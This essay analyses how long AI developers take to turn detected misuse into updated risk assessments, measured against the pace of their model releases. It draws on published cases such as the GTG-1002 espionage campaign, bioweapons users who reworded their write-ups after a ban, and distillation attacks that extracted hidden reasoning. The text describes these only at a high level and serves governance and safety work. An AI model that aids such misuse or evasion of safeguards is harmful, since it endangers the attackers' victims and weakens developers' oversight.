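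A developer can act on a misuse case long before publishing it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic banned the users in its five biological cases and used the findings in its safeguards before it published them in September 2026. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a planned mass attack that the company may have prevented by discovering it early. A long wait for a public report therefore doesn't prove that the developer reacted slowly. But the six steps on Anthropic's threat-intelligence page, from "detect" to "share", don't include revising a risk assessment.

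### How often developers publish misuse reports

People often describe these reports as quarterly. The dates for 2025 and 2026 mostly don't support that.

| Developer | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 February, 5 June, October | 25 February, June, 25 August, 30 September, 8 October | Between four and five months |
| Anthropic | March, August, November | 10 September | Ten months |
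| Google | January, 5 November | 12 February, 11 May, September, November | Ten months |

Google comes closest, but only since November 2025. Its February report came 99 days after the November one, and its May report came 88 days after that. The next two gaps were about four months and two months. Larsen (2026), whose team at Google wrote the May report, calls it the "Q2 2026 AI Threat Tracker" in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*.

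OpenAI's first four reports in the table came three and a half to five months apart. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, calls the June 2025 edition "annual", although the passage he quotes refers to "the three months since our last report". OpenAI has since published more often, but on narrower subjects. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers one campaign. The post of 30 September is about an attempt to copy OpenAI's models, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is again about influence campaigns. An analyst waiting for new evidence about extortion would have found little in these four publications.

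Anthropic promises only "regular" reports. Its latest, released on 10 September 2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. The public therefore waited eight or nine months to read about the earliest cases and a few weeks at most for the most recent.

The time investigators need to write a report adds to the delay caused by the gap between reports. Google's February 2026 report describes the final quarter of 2025, so its observations from that quarter were six to about 19 weeks old at publication.

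### How many models come out in the meantime

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and, on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. That is five new models in 266 days, or one every 53 days on average.

Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the next pair of models to 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which raises the average interval between releases to 57 days. But Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* notes that OpenAI had also upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 a few weeks after Astra's launch. Including that release lowers the average to 49 days.

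The next table applies the 53-day pace to an invented case in which the developer publishes a misuse report every 90 days. A finished investigation therefore waits an average of 45 days for publication.

| Stage | Days | Running total inside the company | Running total for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Investigation | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Hand-over | 5 | 50 | |
| Re-estimation | 10 | 60 | |
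| Approval | 5 | 65 | |
| Wait for the next report | 45 | | 90 |
| Models released meanwhile | | 65 ÷ 53 = 1.2 | 90 ÷ 53 = 1.7 |

Outsiders would read about the case after the developer had released one or two more models, and they would still have to work out what it meant for the risk. The developer's analysts would finish 25 days earlier, but usually still after at least one release.

The real intervals between reports make the public delay longer. A case is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, so with irregular reports, the average wait is more than half the average gap. Between February 2025 and August 2026, the average wait for an OpenAI report was about 57 days, which brings the total to 102 days, or 1.9 models. Anthropic's gaps of five, three and ten months make the average wait

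(5 × 2.5 + 3 × 1.5 + 10 × 5) ÷ 18 = 3.7 months

A developer that reported misuse as rarely as Anthropic and released models as often as OpenAI would release about three models before the public learned of a typical case of misuse, if the public learned of it at all.

Developers also finish a model's assessment before they release the model, which adds to the internal delay. If a developer closes the assessment 20 days before release, a finding has to arrive 20 days sooner to be included, so the 65-day delay effectively becomes 85 days, or 1.6 model releases.

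The 30 days for detection are a guess, and real cases vary widely. The team behind the drone swarm in Anthropic's September report started that work in mid-May 2026, so detection, investigation and publication together took less than four months. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes an Iranian campaign that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. The campaign had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, the earliest in July 2025. In the 15 months between that article and the disclosure, OpenAI released all six models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. CNA doesn't give the date of detection, so OpenAI may have known about the campaign for part of that time.

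### GTG-1002

The best-known case is the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out most of the tactical work. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 (GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", is its label for attackers who misuse AI). Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

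| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Anthropic detects the campaign |
| About 25 September | The ten-day investigation ends |
| 29 September | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 15 October | Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 13 November | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 24 November | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |

About two months passed between detection and publication, and Anthropic released two models in that time. Its risk analysts could have learned the main facts a few days before it released Sonnet 4.5 and almost three weeks before Haiku 4.5. It isn't clear from these dates whether they did, or whether they changed an estimate. Outside experts who assessed either release at the time did not know about the campaign. After publication, they had eleven days to consider it before Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

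The finding about GTG-1002 was still relevant long after Anthropic had replaced the models of September 2025. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic writes that the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Software that anyone can download, such as PentAGI, now reproduces many of them. A developer that had treated GTG-1002 as a problem with one old model would have missed that its methods could spread.

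### What carries over to a new model

Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for measuring cyber risk. It splits the risk into how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much the attacks cost the victim. A developer can use roughly the same split to decide which old misuse findings still apply.

Evidence about who the attackers are and what they want mostly still applies to a new model, because they keep their goals when the model changes. In the case of the operator who gave scientists covert access to Claude, Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that the chikungunya work was continuing with Claude's help within weeks of the ban, and that the write-ups now described the changes to the virus in more harmless terms. A weapons team in Yemen built simulation software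 that doesn't need Claude.

The number of attempts carries over less reliably from one model to the next. A more capable model may attract people who had never tried before, and better safeguards may lead others to switch to a competitor. The developer in the extortion example could start with its estimate of 11.7 attempts a year for the next model, but give that estimate half its original weight.

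Evidence about uplift goes out of date much faster. Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, so the company aimed their safeguards mainly at novices. It no longer judges its current models to be well below that level. If a developer had found no experts misusing Sonnet 4.5 for biology, that would be weak evidence about whether experts will misuse a model that can help them.

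A new safeguard can change an attacker's chances just as quickly. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published results on distillation, the training of one AI model on the answers or reasoning of another. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), automated attacks that tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Applying the old rate to the new model would have overstated the attacks' success by a factor of 270. These are OpenAI's own tests, and real attackers may find methods that its six attacking models didn't try.

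For the extortion example, the developer could treat its findings like this:

| Finding about the old model | Use for the new model |
|---|---|
| People with no hacking background attempt extortion | Keep |
| 11.7 attempts a year | Keep as a starting point, with less weight |
| 15% of attempts succeed | Estimate again, using new tests of the model and its safeguards |
| Each success causes $1 million of harm | Keep for the same kind of victim; check whether the new model can break into better-defended companies |
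| Investigators notice one attempt in five | Measure again with planted accounts |

The EU Code treats models as "similar" if they have roughly the same capabilities. This category is too broad for evidence about safeguards, since two equally capable models can have very different filters. It may also be too narrow for evidence about attackers, since a criminal who succeeded at extortion with a weak model will be at least as interested in a much stronger one, even if the gap in capabilities is too large for the two to count as similar. It would be better to ask separately whether the attackers, the capabilities and the safeguards are similar.

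Research on whether incidents transfer between products is at an early stage. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that recommends past incidents to teams assessing a new AI product, drawing on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate how relevant each incident was to the product it was paired with in 50,000 pairs, then trained a ranking model to predict these ratings from the wording of the descriptions and eight features.

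A match in the type of technology raised the predicted relevance most (with a weight of 1.18), followed by field of use (1.06), scale of operation (0.94) and technical setting (0.86). Model class ranked seventh (0.63). For an email marketing tool, for example, the system recommended an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing messages, while a simpler method that compared only the wording recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

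This is weak support for the view that how people use a product matters more than which model is inside it. GPT-4o judged whether an incident seemed relevant, and nobody checked whether the same harm later occurred with the second product. "Model class" also means a broad architecture, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably count as a match. The 21 people who tried the system found features missing, and Tang and colleagues added 13 more, including existing safeguards. Including safeguards makes sense because an incident that depended on a missing filter should count for less if the new product has one.

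### Ways to shorten the delay

Developers can update a risk assessment faster, make sure the update is finished before a release, or limit what happens while they wait for it, but each option has a drawback.

Developers could set up a continuous internal feed, with investigators sending each confirmed case to the risk analysts the same day. Developers already have the staff to monitor some subjects constantly. Head Topics' *OpenAI and Anthropic build election war rooms to fight AI disinformation* describes a centre that OpenAI opened on 29 October, where more than a dozen people worked around the clock to stop misuse of ChatGPT before the US midterm elections. The staff examined prompts flagged by software, and they warned social media companies about malign activity. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than three weeks after the centre opened, so a finding from the centre could have influenced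 that model's assessment only if somebody passed it on immediately.

In the worked example, a feed would save at most the five days that the hand-over takes. It would save far more at a company whose analysts learn about cases from its published reports. A feed can't shorten detection. If detection alone takes 30 days and the company releases a model every 53 days, there is a 56% chance that a new model comes out before anyone notices the misuse. A feed would also send analysts more false alarms and expose sensitive details to more people, and that exposure is a drawback in cases about weapons.

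**A compulsory check before release.** Shortly before each launch, the developer could list every confirmed case that its analysts have not yet compared with the new model's assessment. A named person would have to either sign a statement that none of these cases could change the verdict or postpone the launch. This would catch findings that arrive after the assessment closes. If 40 cases are open and each takes an hour, the check would take one analyst a week. It could also encourage investigators to close cases too quickly, or managers to discourage them from opening new ones just before a launch, so auditors should look at when cases were opened and closed. I would still put this check ahead of the other options, since a week of one person's time is a small burden compared with releasing a model based on a claim the company already knows is false.

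**Provisional estimates.** An analyst can warn the people preparing the next launch before finishing the calculation. On the day the investigation ends, the analyst could write that successful extortions have probably risen from 0.2 a year to between one and ten, and the full estimate could follow 20 days later. The FAA worked this way after the first 737 MAX crash. A rough number may lead to needless restrictions, or nobody may replace it. Each provisional estimate should therefore have an expiry date, after which the developer can't use it to justify a release.

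A developer can stage access by releasing a model to a small group first or holding back its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI opened GPT-6.2 to paying customers and software developers on the first day, but added filters for some cybersecurity requests. Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that the company is expanding Daybreak, a programme that gives verified security specialists tools with fewer restrictions. For specialists outside the programme, the filters can block legitimate defensive work.

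Staged access gives the developer time to deal with findings about older models, but it produces little new evidence of misuse. If one user in 100,000 attempts extortion, a first stage with 10,000 ordinary users would contain 0.1 extortionists on average, and a group of verified specialists would probably contain fewer. Finding no extortion in the first month is therefore no reason to lower the estimated number of attempts.

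If OpenAI released a model every 90 days instead of every 53, an average of one model would come out during a 90-day delay, down from 1.7. Customers would wait longer for improvements, including safeguards like those that made distillation attacks less successful. Slowing down might also achieve little if only one company did it. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both came out between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, so criminals had other new models to try.

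Slower releases also do not stop misuse of the model already on the market. If lone criminals are using that model for extortion, they can continue for the full 65 days until the developer approves a new estimate, however many models it releases in that time. A delay therefore harms victims even when no launch is due, and developers should measure it in days as well as in the number of models released.
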